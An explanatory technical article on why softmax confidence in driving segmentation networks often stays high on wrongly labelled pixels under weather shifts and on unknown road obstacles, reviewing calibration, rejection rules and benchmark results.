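# Why softmax confidence fails to flag unfamiliar pixels in semantic segmentation for driving

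## What does it mean to reject a pixel, and what must a confidence score do?

Semantic segmentation assigns one class from a fixed list (road, car, person and so on) to every pixel of an image. Self-driving and driver-assistance systems use it to work out which parts of a camera image are free road and which are something to avoid. With each label, a segmentation network produces a softmax confidence, a number between zero and one that looks like the probability that the label is right. A simple safety measure is to ignore labels with low confidence. This works only if wrong labels have low confidence, and they often don't when the objects or conditions were absent from the training data. *Fool Me Once* (Williams, Gadd and colleagues, 2021) shows a network labelling a nearby pedestrian's shirt as sky with high confidence.

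### From camera image to class

Much of the research on this problem starts from one dataset, Cityscapes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes 5,000 finely annotated images recorded from a vehicle in 50 cities, most of them German. Each image took more than an hour and a half to annotate, and 2,975 of them are for training. The team defined 30 classes but excluded the rare ones from the benchmark, leaving 19. Eight cover people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, truck, bus and train), and the other 11 are road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation, sky, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. Annotators marked regions they could not identify as "void", and both training and evaluation skip void pixels. Because the benchmark has no class for "none of these", a network trained on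 it in the standard way cannot give that answer.

In a typical network, an encoder (a stack of layers that slide small filters over the image) shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and attaches a long vector of features to each cell. In the network of Williams and colleagues, the grid has an eighth of the image's height and width, and each cell carries 512 numbers, so a Cityscapes image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels would become a grid of 128 by 256. A decoder then turns the features into 19 raw scores, one per class, and stretches the result back to full size. Both networks tested in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) do this stretching by plain interpolation between neighbouring cells.

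These raw scores are the logits. Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ at one pixel. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19} e^{z_j}}$$

The 19 results are positive and add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$ (which is also the one with the largest logit), and the softmax confidence is that largest value, $\max_k p_k$. It cannot fall below 1/19, or about 0.05. A second common score, softmax entropy, uses all 19 probabilities:

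$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{19} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It reaches its maximum of $\ln 19$, about 2.94 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms), when all 19 classes are equally likely.

Suppose the logits at some pixel are 8 for road, 5 for sidewalk and 0 for each of the other 17 classes. Their exponentials are roughly 2,981, 148 and 1. Road gets a probability of 0.947 and sidewalk 0.047, and the entropy is 0.24 nats. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but two pixels with the same confidence can have different entropies. A pixel split evenly between two classes has a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69 nats. If one class keeps its 0.5 and the rest is spread evenly over the other 18, the entropy rises to 2.14 nats.

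Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss averaged over many pixels, sometimes counting rarer classes more heavily. At one pixel the loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the class the annotator chose. In the example the loss is 0.05 if the annotator chose road, 3.05 if sidewalk, and 8.05 if person. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. But this expectation is an average over images drawn from the same source as the training set. If no training image has a sheep in the road, no part of the loss depends on what the network outputs for a sheep.

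### Unknown objects and changed conditions

Out-of-distribution (OOD) is the usual term for inputs unlike the training data, and it covers two rather different situations.

An unknown object is one whose class is not on the list. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for finding such objects in street scenes, defines an anomaly as anything that cannot clearly be assigned to one of the 19 Cityscapes classes. Its obstacles include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. A car in a novel colour is not an anomaly, because it still belongs to the car class.

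In a condition shift, the classes stay the same but look different because of weather, light, place or camera. A model trained on Cityscapes faces such a shift in heavy rain or snow, because Cordts and colleagues deliberately left out these conditions, which they believed require specialised techniques and datasets.

A confidence score must do different things for unknown objects and condition shifts. On an unknown object, all 19 classes are wrong, so rejecting the pixel is always right. Under a condition shift, the label may still be correct (the sky above a snowy street is still sky), and a score that dropped wherever the image looked strange would cause good labels to be rejected along with bad ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticize much of the OOD literature on this point in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Researchers say they want to catch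 a classifier's failures, but instead test whether a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

The two situations are also hard to tell apart. The India Driving Dataset has the same classes as Cityscapes plus one, the auto-rickshaw. Angus and colleagues found that its buildings and roads, though nominally known classes, were also unfamiliar to the networks, so they scored only cars, as known, against auto-rickshaws, as unknown. Chan and colleagues mention rickshaws as a case where it is unclear whether the object is anomalous.

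### Reasons for being uncertain

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, separate three sources of uncertainty in a prediction. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, such as a blurred boundary or a shape in fog that could be a pole or a person. Model (epistemic) uncertainty is uncertainty about the network's weights, and it shrinks as training data grows. Distributional uncertainty arises when the input is unlike the training data. Malinin and Gales call data uncertainty a "known-unknown" and distributional uncertainty an "unknown-unknown".

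They tell these last two apart by considering many plausible probability vectors for each pixel instead of one. For a familiar but ambiguous pixel, the vectors cluster tightly around "half pole, half person". For an alien pixel, they are widely scattered, with some putting nearly all the probability on pole, some on sky, and so on. The average can be flat in both cases. A standard network outputs only one vector, corresponding to the average, so even when its entropy is high, we can't tell why.

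Williams and colleagues instead follow the common practice of counting distributional uncertainty as part of epistemic uncertainty, yet they also describe it as largely irreducible. A car that meets an unfamiliar object can't reduce this uncertainty on the spot and can only reject the label. Collecting pictures of the object and retraining would help the next version of the network, and Malinin and Gales suggest using detected distributional uncertainty to decide what data to collect.

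### The rejection rule

The rule itself is short, and older than deep learning; Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace it to work by Chow in 1957. Pick a score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$. Accept the predicted class at a pixel if $s \geq \tau$, and otherwise withhold it. Coverage is the share of pixels whose predictions the rule accepts:

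$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of pixels with } s \geq \tau}{\text{number of all pixels}}$$

Raising $\tau$ lowers coverage and is meant to lower the error rate among the remaining pixels. How far the error rate can fall depends on the network's accuracy. If 90% of the labels are right, a perfect score would rank every correct pixel above every wrong one, and the system could accept 90% of pixels without error. At 95% coverage it would have to accept some errors, and accuracy on the accepted pixels would be at most 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. Rabanser and Papernot evaluate real scores by how far the resulting accuracy falls below this maximum.

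When the network rejects a pixel, another part of the car's system has to respond to whatever is there. Angus and colleagues propose treating clusters of rejected pixels as unknown objects. The planner would then proceed with caution or hand control to a safety driver, depending on where the objects are. Guo and colleagues suggest relying more on other sensors. All of these responses have drawbacks, and a system that rejected half the road on every frame would be useless, so papers report error and coverage together.

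The score is usually softmax confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established it as the score for other methods to improve on in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still calls it the canonical baseline for predicting failures. That status is partly deserved, since plain softmax confidence performed best overall when Jaeger and colleagues compared many scores on image classification across a wide range of shifts.

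### Calibration is one demand, ranking another

The rejection rule only compares each pixel's confidence score with a threshold, so what matters is how the score ranks the pixels. The rule never uses the score as a probability, although people often describe the problem with softmax confidence as poor calibration. A score is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Guo and colleagues showed that modern networks tend to be poorly calibrated, with average confidence well above accuracy.

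Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 pixels correctly, and we compare two hypothetical confidence scores. Score A gives 0.99 to each correct pixel and 0.97 to each wrong one. Its average is 0.986 against an accuracy of 0.80, so it is badly overconfident, but rejecting pixels below 0.98 removes all 20 errors and no correct pixels. Score B gives 0.80 to every pixel. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for rejection, because any threshold accepts every pixel or none.

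Real networks show the pattern of score A in a milder form. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%, but a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but its confidence still separated noise from real digits about 90% of the time.

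Improving calibration may not improve rejection, because any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order accepts the same pixels at a given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot tested the most popular adjustment, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant before the softmax. It can reorder predictions slightly when there are more than two classes. On an image-classification dataset with 100 classes, it improved calibration for all three network sizes tested but left the shortfall from perfect rejection largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the predictions, reduced the shortfall most.

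Jaeger and colleagues argue that one can choose $\tau$ without calibrated probabilities by setting it on held-out data, for instance so that at most 5% of accepted predictions are wrong. This works as long as the new images resemble the held-out ones. When the team corrupted the test images, guarantees of this sort began to break, as they had expected. Driving therefore requires more than a correct ranking within each image. For a threshold set on clear days to work at dusk, wrong pixels at dusk must also score below correct pixels at noon.

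So a threshold fails when wrong labels score as high as right ones. An explanation of the failure has to account for that, and not just for high confidence on wrong labels.

### How researchers keep score

Five measures recur. The first, expected calibration error (ECE), concerns calibration alone. It sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the share of the $n$ predictions in each bin:

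$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Score A above has an ECE of 0.186 with ten equal bins, and score B has an ECE of zero.

Three other measures concern ranking. Each needs a group of pixels to detect, called the positives, and a score that should be high for them, such as one minus the softmax confidence. The positives may be misclassified pixels or pixels of unknown objects. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Score A reaches 100% and score B 50%. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged pixels that are positive and recall is the share of positives that the detector flags. The false positive rate at 95%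 recall is the share of negatives that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the positives.

The choice among these measures matters a lot when positives are rare. In the obstacle dataset of Chan and colleagues, obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels and the surrounding road 39% (the benchmark ignores the rest). With those proportions, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% at 95% recall would flag about 17 road pixels for every obstacle pixel it caught, a precision of under 6%. The benchmark uses average precision as its main pixel-level measure because, unlike AUROC and the false positive rate, it changes with the proportions.

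Mean intersection over union (mean IoU) measures how well the predicted labels match the annotation, and it doesn't depend on the confidence scores. For each class, it divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that the network, the annotator or both assigned to that class, then averages the results over the 19 classes. Williams and colleagues compute it on the accepted pixels at different levels of coverage, so it also tests rejection.

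### Why driving needs rejection

A segmentation network that labels a crate as road can cause a crash even when the camera works and the software runs as written. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers such hazards. Its stated goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or shortfalls in performance. Williams and colleagues interpret an earlier version of the standard as requiring designers to minimise unknown unknowns, and argue that a network able to flag its own likely errors would help them do so.

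Angus and colleagues show two storage crates that a network labels almost entirely as road, but with a drop in softmax confidence, so a threshold would have caught the mistake. They also show a flooded road that the network labels as road with little drop in confidence.

The US road-safety agency NHTSA has been examining whether FSD, the driver-assistance system in Tesla cars already on sale, fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and to warn the driver. The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The investigation is continuing as an engineering analysis, according to *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA's letter to Tesla dated July 2. The case concerns a whole vehicle system and is not evidence about softmax scores in particular, but it does show the danger of a system that carries on as normal when it can no longer see the road well.

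### Four proposed causes

Williams and colleagues list four possible reasons why a network stays confident on pixels it gets wrong, and they cite earlier work for each.

1. The softmax has an extra degree of freedom. Adding the same constant to all 19 logits leaves every probability unchanged, so the overall level of the logits drops out of the result. The reference is to Malinin and Gales, in whose framework that level could have encoded how familiar the input is.
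2. Too little regularisation leads to overfitting. Regularisation is any technique that restrains a network from fitting its training set too closely, and Guo and colleagues found that less of it went with worse calibration.
3. The activation functions inside the network are to blame. Most networks use the ReLU, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Hein and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks built this way yield high confidence far from the training data.
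4. The cross-entropy objective itself pushes confidence up. Once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, as Guo and colleagues point out, it can lower the loss further by making its predictions more confident.

The second and fourth causes overlap, and the list cites the same paper for both. Williams and colleagues say that each of the four "may" be responsible. Their experiments compare ways of training on OOD images and do not test the causes one at a time.

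## How badly does softmax confidence fail on new conditions and unknown objects?

Softmax confidence failures are easier to measure under new conditions than on unknown objects. Every pixel still has a correct class that the network can predict, so researchers can compare the network's confidence with its accuracy on streets unlike those in its training set. For unknown objects, researchers test whether confidence drops on the object's pixels and stays high everywhere else.

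### Familiar classes in new conditions

In *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) trained DeepLabV3+, a widely used segmentation network, separately on Cityscapes and on GTA, which has 22,466 training images from a computer game. They tested the Cityscapes network on BDD, an American dataset that includes rain, snow and night, and the GTA network on the real streets of Cityscapes. The ECE values below are in percentage points, so 1.49 means 0.0149 on the scale of the earlier formula.

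| Network and test images | Trained on Cityscapes: accuracy (%) | ECE | Trained on GTA: accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, same dataset | 95.5 | 1.49 | 96.6 | 0.16 |
| Standard network, new dataset | 83.9 | 9.55 | 60.1 | 23.36 |
| Colour augmentation, new dataset | 89.4 | 5.07 | 83.7 | 6.50 |
| Ensemble of five, new dataset | 91.7 | 1.09 | 86.3 | 1.10 |

The GTA network got 40% of the pixels wrong on real streets. If all its calibration error there was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 83%. It had been almost perfectly calibrated on game images, with an ECE of 0.16, so its good calibration on familiar images did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

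Much of the calibration error was easy to remove. Colour augmentation, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and hue of the training images, cut the ECE by 72% in the move from game to street and by 47% on BDD. Some of that improvement comes from better accuracy, since a network that makes fewer mistakes has less to be overconfident about. But the error rates fell by only 59% and 34%, so calibration improved more than accuracy did. Repainting training images in the style of artworks worked about as well on the game-to-street test (an ECE of 5.06). Apparently, much of what made the new images unfamiliar was their colours and textures.

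The ensemble averages the probabilities of five networks, which differ in their encoders and in which of the two augmentations they used. Individually, the networks had an average ECE of 6.08 on the game-to-street test and 4.56 on BDD, so averaging accounted for most of the remaining improvement. It made calibration slightly worse on familiar images. On GTA's own validation set, the ensemble's ECE was 1.02, compared with an average of 0.21 for its members, presumably because averaging lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree, and their confidence was already about right on those images.

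Even with an ECE of about 1, the ensemble's confidence does not reliably separate wrong labels from correct ones. Cygert and colleagues used the ensemble to label Cityscapes images automatically, accepting only pixels with a confidence of at least 0.9. This accepted 70.1% of the pixels, and 92.6% of those labels were right, so the accepted errors make up about 5% of all pixels. Since the ensemble gets roughly 14% of all pixels wrong, well over a third of its errors pass the threshold. The threshold also rejects correctly labelled pixels that make up about a fifth of the image. A perfect ranking would have allowed 86% of the pixels to be accepted with no errors. The ensemble still ranks pixels much better than a single network does. With thresholds set so that 95% of accepted labels were right, its recall was 71.2%, against 56.5% for its largest member.

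### Newer networks, same overconfidence

These were all convolutional networks of the late 2010s. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tested on a large scale whether newer designs have the same problem. The older networks in the study were ResNets with 18, 50 or 101 layers. The newer ones were SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer, which are transformers (networks in which every patch of the image can draw on every other), and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers. All of them were trained on Cityscapes. The team tested them on held-out Cityscapes images, the India Driving Dataset, and ACDC, which covers fog, rain, snow and night, counting only the 19 Cityscapes classes.

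The newer networks coped better with bad weather. From Cityscapes to ACDC, the segmentation error (100 minus the mean IoU) roughly doubled for them and tripled for the ResNets. But the calibration error of every network rose by a factor of about 40.

That factor is relative to a very small number, because de Jorge and colleagues divide every ECE by that of the best-calibrated network on Cityscapes. They also list exact values for eight of their trained networks: 0.65 to 1.93 on Cityscapes, 4.14 to 6.46 on the Indian roads, and 18.36 to 21.37 on ACDC. Each network's ECE on ACDC was 11 to 30 times its own value on Cityscapes. The absolute figure is probably more useful. In bad weather, confidence and accuracy were about 20 points apart, twice the gap that Cygert and colleagues found on BDD, which mixes ordinary daylight scenes with difficult ones.

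Better segmentation barely reduced the ECE. On ACDC, a Segmenter network reached a mean IoU of 63.2% and a ResNet-50 reached 46.7%, yet their ECEs were 18.6 and 19.6. Pretraining on more data didn't help either. Encoders usually start from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When ConvNeXt was pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet instead of the smaller one, its mean IoU on ACDC rose by almost two points, but its ECE also rose, from 18.95 to 20.07.

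### Attempts to correct the confidence afterwards

De Jorge and colleagues tuned temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, on Cityscapes, and it somewhat improved the calibration of every network. But the ECE stayed far higher on Indian roads and in bad weather than on Cityscapes. This is expected because a constant that corrects a gap of one point is much too weak for a gap of twenty, and one cannot tell from the Cityscapes images that a stronger one will be needed.

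One correction that depends on the image sorts the calibration images into clusters (here 16) and fits a temperature to each. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster. This worked well when the calibration images came from all three datasets, and night scenes were assigned to clusters with other night scenes. The gains were small when only Cityscapes images were used, since no cluster suited the night scenes.

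The other method, local temperature scaling, did better. It trains a small extra network to predict a separate temperature for every pixel from the image and the logits. Outside Cityscapes, it had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared, even when the extra network was trained only on Cityscapes. For some segmentation networks, it beat a single temperature fitted to ACDC images themselves. On Cityscapes, plain temperature scaling was still best.

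A follow-up experiment gave the extra network only the logits or only the image. On Cityscapes, the logits alone were enough, and for most networks they gave the best result. On ACDC, the image alone tended to work better than the logits alone, although the results varied between architectures. If this holds up, an image of a foggy street contains information about the segmentation network's reliability that is missing from the logits, or at least hard to recover from them. Part of the problem would then arise before the softmax.

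### Does confidence still rank the errors?

The rejection rule also depends on how well confidence ranks pixels, which calibration doesn't measure. De Jorge and colleagues measured this ranking with the prediction rejection ratio. They rejected pixels one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracked the accuracy of the rest. A score of 100% means every wrong pixel is rejected before any correct one, and zero means the order is no better than random. The ratio corrects for accuracy, so a more accurate segmenter doesn't automatically score higher.

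The older ResNets ranked their errors better than the newer networks on Cityscapes, but worse on ACDC. Among the ResNets, those with higher mean IoU outside Cityscapes ranked their errors worse. A network chosen for its rejection performance on clear German streets could therefore be the wrong one for snow. Local temperature scaling sharply raised the rejection ratio on ACDC but made no significant difference on the other datasets. Unlike a single temperature, it can lower the confidence of one region of the image relative to another.

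The team also tried to identify unfamiliar images as a whole, by testing whether confidence averaged over all pixels was lower for Indian or bad-weather scenes than for Cityscapes. The better segmenters did worse on this test, and the small ResNet-18 did best. AUROC ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 1.0 across the networks, so for the worst of them the average confidence was, if anything, slightly higher on unfamiliar images.

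de Jorge and colleagues conclude that there is no free lunch between robustness and OOD detection. I​t is not clear that this is a loss for safety. The test rewards low confidence on every snowy street, including streets that the network labels correctly, so a network loses points for being rightly confident. This is the mismatch that Jaeger and colleagues criticized. The result on ranking errors is the more relevant of the two, and there the newer networks did improve in bad weather.

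Replacing softmax confidence with entropy made no significant difference to either result.

### The arithmetic of rare pixels

The India Driving Dataset also has objects that no Cityscapes class covers, such as auto-rickshaws, billboards and guard rails. De Jorge and colleagues tested how well low confidence distinguishes these regions from known classes, and most networks had an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Whether that is good enough depends on how much of the image the unknown objects fill.

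Take a Cityscapes-sized image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, or 2,097,152 in all, with a crate on the road that covers 5,000 of them. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the crate's pixels and only 3% of the rest. It catches 4,500 crate pixels. It also flags 3% of 2,092,152 other pixels, which is 62,765. Its precision is

$$\frac{4{,}500}{4{,}500 + 62{,}765} \approx 6.7\%$$

About 14 of every 15 flagged pixels are false alarms, which together cover more than 12 times the area of the crate. Yet the detector's AUROC is at least 87%, because it finds 90% of the crate's pixels at a false positive rate of 3%. Reaching 50% precision at the same recall would require cutting the false positive rate from 3% to about 0.2%.

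If a large animal close to the camera covers 300,000 pixels, the same detector, with the same two rates, has a precision of 83%. Average precision therefore means little unless the share of positive pixels is reported with it. That share is a natural baseline, because a detector that scores pixels at random has an average precision equal to it.

False alarms also differ in how much they matter, which pixel counts don't capture. A planner could ignore thin lines and isolated specks, but a solid, car-sized patch in the middle of the lane would make it brake.

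### Fishyscapes

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) was the first public test of this kind for street scenes. It opens with an image of a tiger on the road, which a DeepLabV3+ network confidently labels as a person.

Photographs of unexpected objects on roads are scarce, so the team pasted objects into Cityscapes images. In the part called Static, the objects come from a standard photo collection and belong to classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes. The team matched them to the look of the scene and added artificial fog to some images. The part called Web is made the same way with objects newly collected from the internet. The team planned to replace it every three months so that nobody could tune a detector to a fixed list of objects. For the same reason, the main test sets are secret, and participants submit a program instead of results.

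The third part, Lost & Found, contains real photographs of obstacles that another group placed on streets and car parks and filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues labelled the whole scene around the obstacles and removed sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes has classes for those. This left 100 images for public validation and 275 for the hidden test.

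On Lost & Found, softmax confidence had an average precision of 1.8% and entropy had 2.9%, compared with 0.3% for random scores. Softmax confidence and entropy both had a false positive rate of 44.8% at 95% recall, so a threshold that catches nearly all obstacle pixels also flags almost half of the other pixels. Well under 1% of the flagged pixels would belong to an obstacle.

The pasted objects in Static were easier to detect. Softmax confidence reached 12.9% and entropy 15.4%, against 2.5% for random scores. But a detector may pick up traces of the editing. After Blum and colleagues improved the blending between the March and June 2019 Web sets, the average precision of one detector based on the network's internal features fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. Softmax confidence barely changed, from 17.7% to 17.8%, so clumsy editing doesn't explain its poor scores.

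Entropy beat confidence on average precision in every part of the benchmark, usually by a few points, while the false positive rates at 95% recall were nearly identical. Entropy seems to rank a few more object pixels at the very top, but it does little for objects that the network confidently mistakes for something else.

### SegmentMeIfYouCan

Chan and colleagues built a two-track benchmark of real images with a greater variety of objects. The anomaly track has 100 images from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 types of object that may appear anywhere in the image. The objects are often large, and anomalous pixels make up about 14% of those scored. The obstacle track has 327 images with 31 types of object, taken in Switzerland and Germany, some in snow or at night. Its objects are small, and scoring covers only them and the road around them. At least three people reviewed each annotation,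 and the test labels are secret.

The table shows average precision on both benchmarks. "Chance" is the score of a random ranking, and the last column lists the best method in each benchmark's own paper. Chan and colleagues did not score plain entropy.

| Test set | Chance (%) | Softmax confidence (%) | Softmax entropy (%) | Best method in the paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 34.3 |
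| Fishyscapes Static | 2.5 | 12.9 | 15.4 | 62.1 |
| Fishyscapes Web, June 2019 | 2.8 | 17.8 | 23.8 | 56.8 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 14.4 | 28.0 | – | 85.5 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 0.3 | 15.7 | – | 85.1 |

Relative to chance, softmax confidence does better on the obstacle track than on the anomaly track. Its score of 15.7% on obstacles is about 50 times the random score, while its 28.0% on anomalies is about twice random. Its false positive rate at 95% recall is also lower on obstacles, at 16.6% compared with 72.0% on anomalies. This is probably because the two tracks use different negatives. On the obstacle track, the detector only has to separate objects from road, a large, common class that networks tend to label with confidence. On the anomaly track, it must also avoid flagging distant trees, fences and everything else that a network labels with low confidence.

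Results on Lost & Found show the same effect. Chan and colleagues measured an average precision of 5.6% for softmax confidence on the Fishyscapes validation images, whose labels cover the whole scene, and 30.1% on a larger set of Lost & Found images where only the road counted. Part of that increase comes from a higher share of positive pixels, but the false positive rate at 95% recall also fell, from 40.5% to 33.2%. Checking which pixels each team scored therefore helps when comparing published numbers for softmax confidence.

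Chan and colleagues also counted objects instead of pixels. For each method they chose the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, and deleted very small flagged regions. In the most lenient version of the count, an object is found if its overlap with the flagged area, measured by an adjusted form of IoU, is more than a quarter. Softmax confidence missed 204 of the 262 anomalies and produced 681 false regions. On the obstacle track it missed 255 of 388 objects and produced 1,494 false regions, between four and five per image. These thresholds were chosen using the correct labels, whereas a car would have to fix its threshold in advance.

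The best method in the paper was a segmentation network retrained to have high softmax entropy on extra images of unfamiliar objects. It missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and produced 151 false regions.

Ensembles greatly improved calibration under a condition shift, but they did not help detect unknown objects. The ensemble that Chan and colleagues tested had an average precision of 17.7% on anomalies and 1.1% on obstacles, both below plain softmax confidence. The comparison is not exact, because the methods don't all use the same underlying network. A possible explanation is that averaging lowers confidence where the networks' predictions differ, but networks trained on the same 19 classes and images may well all classify a crate as road.

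Specialised detectors have since come close to perfect average precision. By April 2026, the best publicly listed results on the benchmark of Chan and colleagues were 96.3% for anomalies and 94.2% for obstacles. An ordinary camera image evidently contains enough information to find most of these objects, so the failure comes from using the plain softmax score of a network with standard training.

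### Where the simple score held its own

Angus and colleagues report better results for softmax confidence. They applied seven scores, most of them developed for classifying whole images, pixel by pixel to PSPNet and DeepLabV3+. One test used cars and auto-rickshaws from the India Driving Dataset, and the other used SUN, a large collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, where everything without a Cityscapes class counted as unknown.

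With PSPNet on the SUN images, the methods ranked in the same order as in image classification. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a pixel's internal features lie from those typical of each class, did best, followed by ODIN, a temperature-scaled version of softmax confidence, and then softmax confidence itself. On the auto-rickshaws, ODIN did best of the three, and the Mahalanobis score fell behind softmax confidence. An extra output branch trained to estimate confidence also did worse than softmax confidence with PSPNet. With DeepLabV3+, the order changed again and depended on the evaluation measure. On the auto-rickshaws, mutual information did best by most measures. It is computed by running the network several times with random units switched off and checking how much the outputs differ.

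ODIN did well only in comparison with weak competitors, and it had an advantage over them because Angus and colleagues chose its temperature using held-out SUN images that contained unknown objects. Every method did much worse on pixels than on whole images, where the original papers had reported values of about 0.95 or higher.

The tests were also lenient in having a high proportion of unknown pixels. The auto-rickshaw test had one unknown pixel for every 7.5 known ones, and the SUN test had one for every three. In the crate example above, there were more than 400 other pixels for every crate pixel.

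Both networks labelled an auto-rickshaw as a car, with about the same entropy as the real cars around it, so no entropy threshold could have rejected the auto-rickshaw and kept the cars. In other places, the score wrongly flagged shaded or distant parts of ordinary streets as unfamiliar. Angus and colleagues used standard image filters to try to remove one common kind of false alarm, the thin lines along the borders between classes, but the measures improved by about a thousandth.

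### What rejection costs the rest of the scene

Average precision doesn't measure how rejecting pixels as unknown affects the known classes. Measuring this requires test data with labels for both known classes and unknown objects. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) provides such labels for camera images, with an anomaly class beside the usual 19 classes. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) provides them for LiDAR, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a cloud of points. Its networks classify points instead of pixels, so the results don't carry over directly to camera images, but the problem and the scores used to detect unknowns are the same.

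DriveOSS has 12,661 scans from clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time drives. Its unknown objects include ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes. LIDO had the best AUROC of the detectors, at 91.7%, but its average precision was 4.4%.

Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 79.4% with one network but only 26.4% with another. Chance is 50%, so with the second network, a randomly chosen unknown point usually had higher confidence than a randomly chosen known one. Entropy followed the same pattern, at 78.4% and 26.6%. Each score was calculated the same way for both networks, so the formula alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

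Yan and colleagues then applied the rejection rule as a car would have to, setting each method's threshold on validation scenes to catch 95% of the unknown points and keeping it fixed for the test scenes. Known points that the rule rejected counted as errors. LIDO's mean IoU on the 19 known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, and its IoU on the unknown objects was 1.1%. Softmax confidence performed best with the laser-only version of a network called LCPS, where mean IoU fell from 33.8% to 20.7%. With the network that gave softmax confidence its highest AUROC, mean IoU fell from 31.1% to 6.8%, because the threshold that caught the unknown objects also rejected nearly all of the road, buildings and vegetation.

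## What is lost when the softmax turns scores into probabilities?

The first of the four proposed causes is that the softmax discards the common level of the logits. If this loss explains why networks are confident about unknown objects, scores computed from the logits should detect them better than softmax confidence does. Logit-based scores usually do perform better, but probably for a different reason.

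### The common level of the logits

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies each exponential by $e^c$, which then cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

The road pixel in the earlier example had logits of 8 for road, 5 for sidewalk and 0 for every other class. If those logits were −2, −5 and −10 instead, road would still get a probability of 0.947.

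The softmax loses only the mean of the logits, which can otherwise be reconstructed from the 19 probabilities. Taking logarithms gives $\ln p_k = z_k - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the subtracted term is the same for every class, so the log-probabilities differ from one another exactly as the logits do. Subtracting the mean from either set therefore gives the same result. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses these equal differences to study commercial language models, whose interfaces typically return log-probabilities but not logits. Softmax confidence and entropy then each reduce the 19 probabilities to one number, which loses much more information than the softmax does.

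### What the level could express

Malinin and Gales interpret the level using the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors with one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. The mean probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. This sum is called the precision, and the higher it is, the more tightly the vectors cluster around their mean. For the earlier shape in fog, with pole and person as the only classes, parameters of 50 and 50 keep the probability of "person" between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95% of the time, while parameters of 1 and 1 make every split between the two classes equally likely.

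If $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the Dirichlet mean is the softmax output. Adding $c$ to every logit multiplies every parameter by $e^c$, which changes the precision but not the mean. The mean could then represent ambiguity and the precision familiarity, but cross-entropy depends only on the mean. Two networks with the same probabilities but different precisions have the same training loss, which is why Malinin and Gales call the precision "degenerate" under standard training.

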